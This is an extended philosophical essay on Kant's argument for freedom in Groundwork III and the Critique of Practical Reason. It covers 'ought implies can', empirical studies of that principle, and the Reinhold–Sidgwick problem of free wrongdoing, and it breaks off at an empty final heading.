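A follower of Hume can accept that she must think of her reasoning as free when she works out what is true, yet deny that reasoning alone ever moves her to act. If she is right, she has reason but no will in Kant's sense, and the argument does not apply to her. Critics including Allison, Karl Ameriks and Sergio Tenenbaum object that Kant never shows that we have such a will. They also object that he uses "free" in two senses, one for the freedom a reasoner must assume and a stronger one for the freedom that binds a will to the moral law. Saunders argues in *Some Hope for Kant's Groundwork III* that Kant's approach survives both objections.

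Another difficulty is that even if everyone had to think of herself as free, and therefore as bound by the moral law, it would not follow that she is bound by it. A man who wrongly believes that he is the executor of his aunt's estate must think of himself as having an executor's duties, but he does not have them. Kant's defenders can answer that this man could discover his mistake, whereas nobody can give up the idea of freedom and continue to deliberate.

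This point is central to Korsgaard's reading. A person need not believe that she is free, but she must "choose as if" she were, even if she thinks her actions are fully determined. Korsgaard imagines that neuroscientists have programmed a device to control your mind, and that you know about it. You decide to spend the morning working, then realize that the device must have produced this decision. Knowing this doesn't help you decide what to do, so you still have to make up your mind.

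Tenenbaum replies in *The Idea of Freedom and Moral Cognition in Groundwork III* that the example shows only that determinism is irrelevant to the decision. Whether an infinitely wise God created the world is also irrelevant to how you should spend the morning, but it does not follow that you must act as if God does or does not exist. Proof that you were free would not help you plan the morning either, so the same reasoning would show that we act under the idea of determinism.

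Tenenbaum grants that determinism, unlike theology, seems to bear on which alternatives are open. A runner who knows that she cannot win the New York marathon does not deliberate about winning it. Korsgaard's claim may therefore be that a person who deliberates must treat her alternatives as open even if she suspects that they are not. But Tenenbaum doubts that this leads to the moral law. People do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so a person might have to think of herself as free without having to think of herself as under the law. Kant also makes the stronger claim that the law is valid for her. An assumption she cannot avoid seems a poor ground for that claim, since the assumption might still be false.

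Tenenbaum also denies that Kant was so unconcerned about determinism. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant writes that moral ideas lose all validity if our will is not free. In the *Groundwork*, he says that we would have to give up freedom if it contradicted nature.

The argument does show that a person deliberating, like the borrower considering whether to lie, cannot settle the question by reflecting that earlier causes have already settled it, because she would still have to decide. But a judge considering whether to punish her is not making her choice, so the assumptions she needed in order to make it do not show that she deserves punishment.

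### The circle Kant finds in his own reasoning

Shortly after this argument, Kant asks why he should subject himself to the moral law at all, and why acting on it should have greater worth than any other interest. He writes that "we can give no satisfactory answer" to someone who asked this.

Kant then describes an apparent circle in which we assume that we are free in order to think of ourselves as under moral laws, and then think of ourselves as under these laws because we have assumed that we are free. Freedom and the will's own lawgiving are both autonomy, so neither can be the ground of the other. Kant compares them to fractions of equal value, in the way that 2/4 and 3/6 both reduce to 1/2. Showing that the two concepts are equivalent does not show that we are free or under moral laws.

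The reciprocity thesis creates the problem, because if freedom and the moral law imply each other, neither can be used to prove the other to someone who doubts both. Kant later describes the fault as begging the question, and says that "well-disposed souls" might grant him the assumption but that he could never prove it. It is unclear whether he had in fact begged the question, since he had just argued for the idea of freedom from what it is to judge, without mentioning morality. Perhaps he saw that this argument shows only what a rational being must presuppose, and that a reader who accepts more than that might do so because of a moral conviction she already holds.

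### Two standpoints

To escape this difficulty, Kant asks whether we take one standpoint when we think of ourselves as free causes and another when we observe our actions as events. He argues that because we don't choose what our senses present to us, they acquaint us with things only as they affect us. He calls these *appearances* and contrasts them with *things in themselves*, which we must assume lie behind appearances but cannot know. He applies the same distinction to self-knowledge. When the borrower notices her fear or her hopes, she knows herself only as she appears to herself.

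She also finds in herself the capacity to reason, which is active. The understanding is active too, but its concepts only put order into what the senses supply. Reason produces ideas that go beyond anything in sensation, and Kant infers that a rational being must count herself as belonging to a "world of understanding" as well as to the world of sense. In the world of sense she falls under natural laws, and in the world of understanding under laws grounded in reason alone. Freedom is independence from the causes in the world of sense, and autonomy and the moral law come with it. Kant believes he has escaped the circle because his argument for freedom starts from the activity of reason and not from morality.

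Kant also uses this to explain how there can be an "ought". The borrower would always act as the moral law requires if she belonged only to the world of understanding, and would always follow desire if she belonged only to the world of sense. Since she belongs to both, acting as the law requires is something she *ought* to do. Kant gives the law priority because the world of understanding "contains the ground of the world of sense", and therefore of its laws.

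As confirmation, Kant describes a hardened scoundrel who hears examples of honesty and of kindness that required great personal sacrifice. Kant is sure that even this man wishes he were like that, and free of the inclinations that prevent it. The man expects no pleasure from this, only "a greater inner worth of his person". Kant takes this to show that the scoundrel can adopt the standpoint of a free being and, from that standpoint, recognises the law he breaks.

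According to McCarty's *About the Groundwork*, no one seems to endorse this deduction without reservation, and only a few consider it successful in any way. One reason is that the activity Kant appeals to is thinking. A mathematician goes beyond her senses when she reasons about infinity, but it does not follow that reason alone could make her keep a promise when doing so is against her interests.

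The claim about grounds is also hard to use. If the world of understanding grounds everything in the world of sense, it grounds the borrower's lie as much as her honesty. Kant says that her intelligence is her "authentic self" and that, as a human being, she is only an appearance of it. An unrepentant liar could reply that she identifies with her desires. Kant's example of the scoundrel who wishes to be better does not settle the matter either. Some scoundrels may have no such wish, and in others it may come from their upbringing, like children's admiration for honesty.

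O'Neill, by contrast, thinks that with the change of standpoint Kant stops trying to prove first that human beings are rational and then that they are free. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant writes that reason "has no dictatorial authority" and compares its verdict to an agreement among free citizens, each of whom may object. A person who lets a church, a state or her own preferences decide what she thinks has stopped reasoning. On this view, a principle counts as rational only if people who discipline their own thinking could follow it, and O'Neill proposes that the categorical imperative is the supreme principle of all reason, theoretical as well as practical.

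Her reading helps explain why obeying reason is not another form of heteronomy. It is less effective against the egoist, who may welcome objections to his beliefs and still refuse to let other people's interests limit what he does.

Scholars also disagree about whether Kant abandoned the argument. Rudy Hiller (2016), in *The Deductions of Freedom/Morality-as-Autonomy and the Categorical Imperative in Groundwork III*, finds a deduction of freedom on theoretical grounds in *Groundwork* III. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, published three years after the *Groundwork*, Kant says instead that we learn of our freedom through our consciousness of the moral law, which he calls a *fact of reason*. According to a review of *Kant's Conception of Freedom* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Allison places the crucial turn in Kant's thinking about freedom between these two works.

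Tenenbaum doubts there was a reversal. Kant never acknowledged one, and Tenenbaum finds no new view about freedom or morality in the later book that would explain one. He argues that Kant already believed in 1785 that we know of our freedom only through the moral law. If so, Kant was never trying to persuade someone who accepts that she is rational but doubts that she has any duties.

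## From "you ought" to "you can"

If freedom and the moral law imply each other, a person can infer either one from the other, but she has to be sure of one first. Kant started from freedom in the *Groundwork* but from the moral law in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, and he explains why in a footnote to the preface of the *Critique*. He expects readers to find it inconsistent that he calls freedom the condition of the moral law yet says that we become conscious of freedom only through the law. He answers that freedom is the *ratio essendi* of the law, the ground of its existence, while the law is the *ratio cognoscendi* of freedom, the ground of our knowing about it. These claims are not circular, just as a fire can produce smoke and someone across the valley can learn of the fire from the smoke.

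Kant argues that our knowledge cannot start from freedom, because we are not directly conscious of it, our first concept of it being negative, and we cannot infer it from experience, which shows us only events that follow from earlier events. But we become conscious of the moral law as soon as we form a maxim. Kant adds that freedom explains nothing in nature and leads theoretical reason into contradictions, so nobody would have been rash enough to bring it into science if morality had not forced it on us.

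Paul Guyer, in Routledge's *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)* (1998), finds two faults in the earlier proof. In it, Kant claimed positive knowledge of things in themselves, which his own theory rules out. The proof also implied that our real conduct necessarily follows laws of reason. As the philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected a century later, a wrongdoer would then not be rational, and so not responsible. The new argument avoids Sidgwick's objection, because a person may be able to do what she ought and still not do it.

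### The gallows

Kant claims that experience confirms this order and offers a thought experiment in two parts. A man says that his lust is irresistible whenever the desired object and the opportunity are present. Kant asks whether he would still give in if a gallows stood in front of the house and he would be hanged on it immediately afterwards. Kant thinks the man would clearly say no. Kant then supposes that the man's prince orders him, under threat of the same immediate execution, to give false evidence against an honourable man whom the prince wants to destroy. The man may not venture to say whether he would refuse, but he must admit without hesitation that he could. Kant concludes that the man judges that he can do something because he is conscious that he ought to, and so discovers a freedom he would otherwise never have known about.

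The first case shows only that the man was wrong to think he couldn't resist his lust. Scholten (2020), in *Ought implies can, asymmetrical freedom, and the practical irrelevance of transcendental freedom*, compares it to a test courts use, which is whether the defendant would have committed the crime with a police officer at his elbow. If not, he could have resisted the impulse. But another desire holds the man back. Scholten points out that he is probably so sure he would control his lust because he believes he couldn't resist the wish to stay alive. A dog that leaves meat alone when it sees a raised stick has the same sort of control.

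In the second case, love of life inclines the man to lie. Kant chooses this desire because it is about as strong as a desire can be, and the first case has just shown that it is stronger than lust. If the man can refuse the prince, he can act against even this desire, so he is independent of his desires in general.

The man's first answer is a prediction based on comparing two desires and knowing which is stronger. His judgement that he could refuse the prince rests on his duty rather than on an estimate of his courage, so it is not a prediction. He can consistently think that he is likely to give in and that he could refuse. If he does give in, this will not prove that he could not have refused, just as a pianist's wrong note does not prove that she could not have played the right one. Kant has a good reason to keep the two judgements separate, because if "I could refuse" meant "I probably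 would", a man could weaken his duty by becoming more cowardly.

A follower of Hume can explain the man's judgement differently. The man may have heard of people who died rather than betray a friend, or he may imagine how ashamed he would be, and so think that a strong enough desire might move him to refuse. Not everyone would give the answer Kant expects, either. A man could intelligibly say "I ought to refuse, but I know I couldn't." To show that he is mistaken, Kant needs to establish that the man has a duty to refuse, and that people can do whatever they have a duty to do.

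### The fact of reason

Kant does not try to prove that we have duties, but calls our consciousness of the moral law a *fact of reason*, meaning that we do not derive it from anything we knew beforehand. The law would follow by analysis if we already knew that we were free, but to know this directly we would need an intellectual intuition, a way of perceiving things without the senses, which human beings lack. Kant also insists that the fact of reason is not an empirical one, such as a finding about human psychology.

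Kant supports the claim by describing how people judge. Suppose an acquaintance admits that he gave false evidence. He pleads a sacred duty to look after his own happiness, lists what he gained, and explains how carefully he guarded against detection. Kant says that you would laugh in his face or shrink back in disgust. A gambler who loses may be annoyed at his own folly, but one who wins by cheating must despise himself when he compares his conduct with the moral law. By the standard of prudence, the cheat did well, so he must be judging himself by some other standard.

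An obvious objection is that Kant has merely asserted what he needed to prove. Until its last chapter, the *Groundwork* left open whether duty was an illusion, and someone under that illusion would also be conscious of duty. The cheat may despise himself only because his parents taught him to. He would then be like the man who wrongly believes he is his aunt's executor and feels bound by duties he does not have.

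The best reply is that a first principle cannot be proved in the way the critic wants. Kant says that we become conscious of practical laws in the same way as theoretical ones, "by attending to the necessity with which reason prescribes them". Nobody can derive the principle of non-contradiction from something more basic, since every derivation relies on it. If the moral law has the same standing in practical reasoning, we can support it only by pointing out judgements in which people already use it.

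On this reading, Kant uses the moral law to justify the belief in freedom and does not try to justify the law itself. The *Critique of Pure Reason* had shown only that freedom is not impossible. The moral law adds something positive by stating the law on which a free cause would act. Kant calls this contribution a "credential", and scholars disagree about what it supports. Sargentis, in *Obligation, Ability and the Deduction of Freedom*, reports that Lewis White Beck and John Rawls take it to confirm the moral law in turn. He sides with Jochen Bojanowski and Jens Timmermann, who think it supports only freedom. If the law needed outside support, he argues, Kant could not begin from it as a fact.

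The comparison with logic is limited because someone who rejects the principle of non-contradiction cannot argue for anything, whereas the rational egoist can plan, argue and give reasons while rejecting the moral law. So the reply clears Kant of a blunder but gives the egoist no reason to change his mind. Kant's argument can still persuade someone who accepts that she ought not to lie but doubts that she is free to refrain.

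### Two principles

Her doubt depends on how "ought" and "can" are connected. "Ought implies can" is a conditional statement: if a person ought to do something, then she can do it. It does not say whether anyone has duties or abilities. To get a conclusion, one has to add a second premise, and there are two ways to do this:

- She ought to do it, so she can.
- She cannot do it, so it is not the case that she ought to.

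Scholten calls the first use capacity-expanding and the second duty-restricting. A borrower who pleads that she is too afraid of ruin to turn down the loan, and so has no duty to, is using the principle to restrict her duty. Kant would answer that she ought to turn it down and therefore can. Both inferences are valid, so the dispute is about which premise is better supported. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that we must estimate people's moral capacity by the law, not by what we know of them from experience. Deligiorgi (2018), in *The 'Ought' and the 'Can'*, notes that moral theorists usually invoke the principle to fit duties to human capacities, which Kant did not intend.

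Robert Stern goes further and argues that Kant only ever infers abilities from duties. In *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can*, Kahn cites passages that count against this. Kant says, for example, that there is no duty to love, because nobody can love at will, and that it would not be a duty to aim at an effect that was impossible in experience. Kahn seems right, since anyone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" must also accept that there is no duty to do what one cannot do. Kant's unusual claim is that experience cannot show that a man is unable to resist a temptation, though it can show that he is unable to lift a boulder.

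"You can because you ought" differs from the conditional "ought implies can" because it takes the duty as given. It means that people learn of the ability from the duty, not that the duty creates the ability. According to Sargentis, Timmermann thinks that the principle combines "ought implies can" with the premise that we really are under an "ought". This would explain why philosophers who accept the conditional often reject Kant's version. Sargentis holds that Kant does not need the conditional in the gallows case, because the man's consciousness of the command is already an awareness that he is free. This may describe the man's experience well, but Kant still needs the conditional to answer someone who feels the force of the command and sincerely denies that he could obey it.

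Guyer observes that Kant never argues for the conditional, although it seems fair. Kahn reconstructs an argument for it from Kant's other views:

1. If a person morally ought to do something, she has most reason to do it.
2. If she has most reason to do it, then in a possible world where reason governs her, she does it.
3. If there is a possible world in which she does it, she can do it.
4. So if she ought to do it, she can.

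Kahn says the argument depends on reason always being able to govern a person. This makes it awkward to use in a proof of freedom. A follower of Hume will reject the argument because he denies that reason alone can ever govern anyone, which is the very point on which Kant wants to convince him. The argument shows that the principle belongs with the rest of Kant's ethics, but it doesn't independently support the claim that we are free.

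### What "can" means

Commentators also disagree about which ability an "ought" requires. Korsgaard, relying on the gallows passage, thinks Kant means that we can be motivated to do what we know we ought to do. She denies that he promises we will succeed. Barbara Herman thinks he means a general physical ability to do actions of the relevant type. If he meant the ability to do the particular action, she argues, a debtor could escape his debt by squandering the money the day before it was due. Markus Kohl thinks Kant means both a power of the will and a general physical ability. Kahn rejects all three readings and holds that an "ought" requires the ability to do the particular action now, including knowing how to do it.

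Kohl gives the example of Meg, who sees a child in the path of traffic. The readings have different consequences depending on what is wrong with her legs.

| Reading | What "ought" requires | Meg's legs are broken | Meg gets a sudden cramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | Power to be motivated by duty | Duty can remain | Duty can remain |
| Herman | General physical ability | No duty to run to the child | Duty remains |
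| Kohl | Power of the will and general physical ability | No duty to run to the child | Duty to aim at the rescue remains |
| Kahn | Ability to do this action now, and know-how | No duty to run to the child | No duty to rescue, but a duty to try |

Kahn answers Herman that a debtor who squanders the money has already violated his obligation, so his later inability doesn't excuse him. Kahn also cites the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where Kant says that an action we ought to do must be possible under natural conditions. But Kant adds in the same sentence that these conditions concern only the effect of a choice, not the choice itself. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that everyone can always satisfy the categorical command, because it concerns only the maxim. He says that people can seldom follow advice about happiness, because that also requires the physical power to bring something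 about.

These passages are consistent if Kant has two abilities in mind. Suppose a borrower honestly promises to repay a loan, but thieves take the money on the morning the loan is due. She cannot repay it that day, and Kahn may well be right that she has no duty to do the impossible. But even after the theft, she can hold to the maxim of repaying her debts, and she can tell the lender what happened and start saving again. The gallows example also concerns the ability to hold to a maxim, since the man is physically able to speak and only needs to be able to choose the truth despite his fear.

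Scholten proposes that an "ought" requires even less, only that, for all the person knows, she can do what it demands. He imagines that the prince has implanted a device in the man's brain that will make him give the false evidence if he is about to refuse. The man, unaware of the device, thinks about his duty but gives in out of fear, so the device never operates. Scholten says that the man ought to have refused, and that this duty guided his thinking, even though he could not have refused. He adds that Kant writes of what the man "judges" he can do.

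A defender of the stronger reading can reply that the man could at least have begun to refuse, since otherwise the device would have had nothing to react to. A passage that Sargentis quotes is also less favourable to Scholten. In it, Kant says that the moral law proves that freedom is actual, not only possible, in beings who recognise the law as binding on them. If Scholten were right about what "ought" requires, the gallows case would show only what a person under a duty has to believe, and an unfree being could have duties as long as it did not know it was unfree.

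### Asking ordinary speakers

Since 2015, researchers have tested whether non-philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". For *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015), Buckwalter and Turri ran eight online experiments in the United States, with about 40 participants in each condition. In the first, Walter promises to pick up Brown from the airport, but a serious car accident leaves Walter physically unable to go. Participants chose among four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Eighty per cent chose the statement that Walter was obligated to pick up Brown but not physically able to do so.

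Buckwalter and Turri found the same result with other stories. Ninety-three per cent said that a lifeguard had a duty to rescue two swimmers who were too far apart for her to reach both. Ninety-five per cent said that a man paralysed from birth ought to save a drowning girl. When the researchers returned to Walter's accident, 85 per cent of one group again said that he was obligated but unable, but 97 per cent of a second group, asked about blame, said that he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

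Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, varied whether the inability was the person's own fault. Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way. In the other he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants rated, from −50 to 50, whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. 68 per cent denied it when the car had broken down, while 60 per cent agreed when Adams had stayed at home on purpose. In a second experiment, judgements about what a person ought to do correlated with judgements of blame but not of ability.

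In *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, the same team (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) argue that these findings refute the principle as a conceptual truth. Competent speakers who know that Pat is not male will not call Pat a bachelor. If "ought" contained "can" as "bachelor" contains "male", they would not say that Adams ought to do what they know he cannot do. One participant wrote that Adams "won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to".

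Later work suggests that many participants did not mean what the researchers took them to mean. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, first repeated the Walter experiment, and 88 per cent chose "obligated, but not able". They then changed the connecting words and asked other participants to choose between "obligated even if he is not able" and "not obligated because he is not able". Only 5 per cent said that Walter was obligated. In another study, they asked people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether Walter was *still* obligated after the accident. Of the 31 who agreed that he was literally unable to go, 23 said no, and many explained that he had been obligated until the accident. With a redesigned questionnaire, 126 of 127 participants said that Walter was no longer obligated. The majorities were smaller when lives were at stake: 79 per cent for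 the lifeguard and 73 per cent for the drowning girl. Some of those who disagreed explained that the person should at least try.

The philosopher Yishai Cohen's version of the principle allows for this because it requires the obligation and the ability to exist at the same time. A past obligation followed by a present inability is then no counterexample. This does not resolve the Adams case, because the researchers asked specifically about 11:45, and Kurthy and colleagues did not test cases in which the inability was the person's own fault. But Kahn's answer to Herman also applies here. Adams wronged Brown when he chose not to leave at 11:30, and participants may have said that he "ought" to be at lunch as a way of holding him responsible for that choice.

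Interviews support this interpretation. Kyle Thompson repeated one of the experiments with a similar story about a trip to the cinema, and asked participants to think aloud and then explain their answers. Schwitzgebel (2022) reports in *Qualitative Research Reveals a Potentially Huge Problem for Standard Methods* that Thompson got the same ratings as before, but found that almost 90 per cent of participants kept to the principle. Some had taken "ought to make it" to mean "ought to try", and others "should have left earlier". Schwitzgebel supervised Thompson's doctorate, so he is not a neutral judge, and in the comments below his post Turri asked how many of the other experiments the interviews could explain. Turri's own account of the mixed results, in *how ought exceeds but implies can* (2017), suggests that people use "ought" both to describe responsibilities and to encourage others to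 fulfil them, and that only the encouragement depends on ability.

These experiments are evidence about how English speakers use "ought", "obligated" and "duty". They count against the view that the principle is true because of what those words ordinarily mean. Kant's claim is about what a law of reason can demand of a will, and he could accept that people also use "ought" to assign blame or express regret. Henne and colleagues acknowledge that some arguments for the principle, such as those based on the nature of deliberation, don't depend on the meanings of words, though they think these arguments fail for other reasons. Most of the stories also involve a different kind of inability from the one at issue in Kant's gallows example. Accidents, paralysis and distance prevent people from carrying out a choice, while the question about the man under the gallows is whether he can make the choice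 at all.

One condition comes closer to his situation. Some of Buckwalter and Turri's participants read that clinical depression, rather than an accident, had left Walter psychologically unable to go to the airport. Most (88 per cent) again chose "obligated" but "not able". Yet only 32 per cent then said he was "literally unable" to go, compared with 100 per cent for the accident. Perhaps the others reasoned as Kant thinks the man under the gallows does, and concluded that Walter could go because he ought to. Buckwalter and Turri suggest instead that people underestimate how disabling mental illness can be. If they are right, Kant's inference calls for caution, since someone who is sure that another person has a duty may be too quick to conclude that he can do it.

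## Whether a free being can choose to do wrong

The man under the gallows learns that he could refuse the prince, but Kant's argument leaves open what he is doing if he gives in. If giving in is merely what happens when his freedom fails, it is hard to see how anyone could blame him. Several of Kant's statements about freedom seem to have this consequence. For the borrower who makes the false promise, the difficulty runs as follows:

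1. A free will is one that acts on the moral law.
2. The borrower who promises falsely does not act on the moral law.
3. So she does not act freely.
4. People are to blame only for what they do freely.
5. So she is not to blame for her false promise.

The same argument would excuse every wrongdoer, which Kant could not accept. He insists on the fourth premise, and the second only describes what the borrower does. That leaves the first to reject, but he seems to hold it when he writes that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same. Philosophers call this the *Reinhold–Sidgwick problem*, after Karl Leonhard Reinhold, who raised it in Kant's lifetime, and Henry Sidgwick, who raised it again a century later.

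### Sidgwick's two kinds of freedom

Sidgwick, in *The Kantian Conception of Free Will* (1888), argued that Kant used the word "freedom" for two different things without noticing. *Good* or rational freedom is acting as reason directs, so a person has more of it the more rationally she acts. *Neutral* or moral freedom is the power to choose between good and evil, and a person shows it equally whichever she chooses. Someone who can get a loan only by lying shows both kinds of freedom if she refuses because lying is wrong, but only the neutral kind if she lies.

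Sidgwick did not object to either notion on its own. He noted that people speak of slaves of passion but never of a slave of reason. He distinguished both notions from *capricious* freedom, the power to act without any motive, which the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid defended and Kant rejected. Sidgwick thought that readers had focused on Kant's rejection of capricious freedom and so had missed the ambiguity between the other two notions.

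Sidgwick found neutral freedom, the freedom to choose between good and evil, mainly where Kant discusses responsibility. Kant says that a thief could have refrained from stealing because the thief, considered apart from time, is the source of his own bad character. A saint must be the source of a good character in the same way, so this kind of freedom cannot favour good over evil. But when Kant wants to show that reason can move us by itself, he often identifies the will with practical reason, and a will identical to reason cannot choose between reason and desire.

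Sidgwick conceded that a will "under" moral laws might sometimes break them. But Kant also calls freedom a causality that follows unchanging laws. If a free will works by these laws, then a will must obey them to the extent that it is free, and wrongdoing must come from something other than freedom.

Kant could remove the ambiguity by keeping only one of the two meanings, but Sidgwick thought that either choice would seriously damage his theory. If Kant kept only neutral freedom, he would have to abandon or greatly change what he says about heteronomy. The scoundrel would express himself as fully in choosing a bad life as the saint does in choosing a good one, and natural causes would explain each of the saint's actions just as well as each of the scoundrel's. Kant's claim that we realise our true selves by obeying the law would then be "idle rhetoric". Keeping only good freedom would do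 even more damage, because Kant's defence of moral responsibility depends on tracing a bad character to a free choice, which he could no longer do.

Neutral freedom does less damage to Kant's account of heteronomy than Sidgwick supposed. Kant can call a maxim heteronomous because of where its content comes from. The lying borrower's maxim gets its content from the loan she wants, even if she adopts the maxim freely. Kant would only have to stop describing her as a captive of nature. But neutral freedom is also a problem for the reciprocity thesis. Kant argued that every cause has a law and that only the moral law could be the law of a free cause. If the borrower lies freely, her will is a free cause that seems to follow some other law, or none.

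### The controversy of 1788–1793

*Kant on Freedom* (Ware, 2023) traces the first dispute about this problem to Johann August Heinrich Ulrich, a Jena professor who published *Eleutheriology, or Concerning Freedom and Necessity* in 1788. Kant had argued that everything we observe a person do follows from earlier causes, but that the character we observe is grounded in an *intelligible character*, which is what the person is as a thing in herself, outside time. Ulrich replied that this character must also have laws and cannot change, so that "necessity reigns here too". If the person could have chosen otherwise, he argued, nothing would decide her choice and it would be mere chance, and he insisted that there was no middle way. According to Walsh, C. J. Kraus wrote a critical review of the book using notes Kant supplied, and argued that Ulrich's determinism left no room for obligation or for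 *imputation*, the judgement that a person is responsible for an action.

Carl Christian Erhard Schmid, a younger colleague of Ulrich's, considered himself a follower of Kant. But he accepted that necessity and chance were the only alternatives, and he chose necessity. In his *Attempt at a Moral Philosophy* (1790), he asked why reason, if it is our true self, does not always make us act morally. Walsh (2023), in *C.C.E. Schmid and the Doctrine of Intelligible Fatalism*, explains his answer, which one can set out in four steps:

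1. When reason fails to move someone, the failure must have a ground, because chance would be irrational.
2. The ground cannot be anything in the world of sense, because appearances depend on things in themselves and cannot act on them.
3. So something among things in themselves obstructs reason, although we cannot know what it is.
4. Given this obstacle, reason could not have succeeded.

Schmid called this doctrine *intelligible fatalism*. In the second edition of his book, he wrote that immoral actions depend on a lack of freedom. He therefore accepted that the lying borrower does not act freely, but he still wanted to hold her responsible.

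Critics thought this impossible. In an anonymous review, Karl Heinrich Heydenreich wrote that the doctrine "precludes a genuine theory of duty". Another critic, J. C. Schwab, quoted Schmid's statement that there is no blame at all in the judgement of an infinite being. Walsh answers that Schwab ignored the reference to an infinite being. God would know what obstructs a person's reason, but human beings do not. When the borrower considers whether to lie, she is aware of the moral law and her desires, but of nothing that forces her to lie. On Walsh's reading, Schmid's concepts of obligation and blame belong to this practical point of view, and a theory about unknown obstacles cannot affect them. Walsh compares Schmid with the contemporary philosopher Hilary Bok, who connects freedom with the options a person regards as open to her, given the limits of her knowledge.

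This defence makes good sense of how the borrower deliberates, but it is less convincing once she has lied. Suppose a lender learned that some kind of seizure had caused every broken promise. He could stop blaming people without knowing which kind. Schmid likewise does not know what obstructed the borrower's reason, but he thinks we must assume that something did. Walsh stresses that Schmid assumes this only to avoid the idea of chance and does not claim to know it is true. Even so, anyone who accepts the assumption has a reason to doubt that the borrower deserves punishment.

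Reinhold, who had become famous for popularizing Kant's philosophy, thought that Schmid had made imputation impossible. He offered an alternative in the second volume of his *Letters on the Kantian Philosophy* (1792), where he described two drives in every human being. The selfish drive demands the satisfaction of desire, and the unselfish drive expresses the moral law's demand. In every act of will, a person consciously puts one of these demands above the other. Reinhold defined freedom as the capacity to decide for or against the law in this way. He held that practical reason produces the law involuntarily, so freedom belongs to the person who decides how to respond to it. On this view, the borrower's lie is free in the same sense as her refusal to lie would have been.

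Reinhold believed that Kant agreed with him. In an essay on radical evil, published in April 1792 and later the first part of the *Religion*, Kant wrote that the good or evil in a person must come from her free power of choice, since otherwise nobody could impute it to her. Walsh thinks the two men probably reached this view independently, because Reinhold had already given his definition in a letter of March 1792. But they disagreed about what lies behind a particular choice. Kant appealed to a basic maxim, adopted outside time, that ranks a person's incentives, whereas Reinhold recognised only her conscious decision on each occasion. In February 1793, Reinhold wrote to his friend Jens Baggesen that he still found Kant's essay incomprehensible, because he could not conceive of any ground for a maxim except freedom itself.

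In April 1793, Leonhard Creuzer sent Kant a copy of his *Skeptical Observations on the Freedom of the Will*. Creuzer argued that if a person can choose either for or against the law, nothing explains why she chooses one and not the other, so her choice is mere chance, even if she makes it outside time. He raised this objection against both Kant's essay and Reinhold. Ware points out that Kant had used the same argument in 1755 against followers of the philosopher Christian August Crusius. No evidence survives that Kant replied to Creuzer or read his book.

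Salomon Maimon, another early critic, raised a similar objection in his correspondence with Reinhold. He wrote that if the stronger of the two drives wins, natural laws determine what the person does, and if her decision does not depend on the stronger drive, it depends on chance. Reinhold protested that on his view the will depends on itself, as "a first cause", and asked whether Maimon could not think of such a thing. Maimon answered that he could, but that thinking of such a cause was the same as thinking of nothing.

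Reinhold was right that a choice can lack a determining cause without being an accident. The borrower who lies does so because she needs the money, and that reason explains her lie. If she had refused, her recognition that lying is wrong would have explained her refusal. But nothing explains why she acted on one of these reasons instead of the other. To show that her choice is mere chance, Maimon would have to show that she cannot control it unless such an explanation exists. He relied on the principle that everything has a sufficient reason, but someone who believes in first causes has already rejected that principle, at least for free choices.

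### Legislative will and power of choice

In the *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguished two things he had often called "will". The *legislative will* (*Wille*) is practical reason as the source of the moral law. The *power of choice* (*Willkür*) is the capacity to adopt maxims that follow the law or violate it. The borrower's legislative will forbids her to lie, and she uses her power of choice to adopt a maxim of lying or of refusing to lie. Kant says that only the power of choice can be free, and that the legislative will is neither free nor unfree because it only gives the law.

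The distinction seems to solve the problem about the borrower, because the false promise comes from the power of choice and not from the legislative will, which always agrees with the moral law. Sidgwick's point that a will identical with reason cannot choose between reason and desire would then apply only to the legislative will. Guyer holds that Kant was always committed to this distinction, even before he had words for it.

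But Kant then rejects Reinhold's definition of freedom of choice as "the ability to make a choice for or against the law". He calls the possibility of departing from the law an incapacity, and he argues that the wrong choices we observe are only appearances, whereas freedom belongs to us as things in themselves. Accepting that something happens also differs from making it part of a definition. For example, anyone who can add can also get a sum wrong, but nobody would define the ability to add as the power to get sums right or wrong.

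The philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte had made a similar criticism four years earlier in his review of Creuzer's book. Ware reports that Fichte accused Reinhold of mistaking the way choice appears to us for a property of the will itself. Kant's remarks still surprised Reinhold. According to Walsh, he thought they were either unintelligible or untenable given what Kant had written about imputation in the *Religion*. Guyer believes that Kant and Reinhold disagreed only about what a definition should include. If so, Kant still thought that the borrower could freely choose to lie.

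The disagreement may have been more fundamental, because Reinhold's definition also affects the authority of the moral law. Kant had claimed that the law binds us unconditionally because it is the law of our own will. In 1797, the philosopher F. W. J. Schelling objected that Reinhold had turned it into a demand that reason makes on a separate will. If the will is independent of both reason and desire, the borrower can ask why she should obey her reason, just as she could ask why she should obey a ruler.

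Morgan, in *The Problem of Imputability in the Kantian Aftermath*, finds an arguably genuine dilemma in this controversy. Kant needs to explain how people can be responsible for wrongdoing and also show that the moral law binds them categorically, but the claims he needs for each seem incompatible. If the will is directed towards the moral law by its nature, it is hard to explain how it can freely do wrong, but if it is equally open to good and evil, it is hard to explain why it must prefer the good. Kant's rejection of Reinhold's definition makes sense as an attempt to protect the law's authority, although he does not give this reason.

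Fugate (2012), in *On a Supposed Solution to the Reinhold/Sidgwick Problem*, denies that the 1797 text solves the problem, arguing that the text does not support the popular solution and that this solution conflicts with other arguments central to Kant's moral thought. The distinction assigns the borrower's lie to her power of choice but does not explain how that power can be free when it departs from the law. Reinhold's definition would have explained this, but Kant rejected that definition.

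### Freedom as a two-way power

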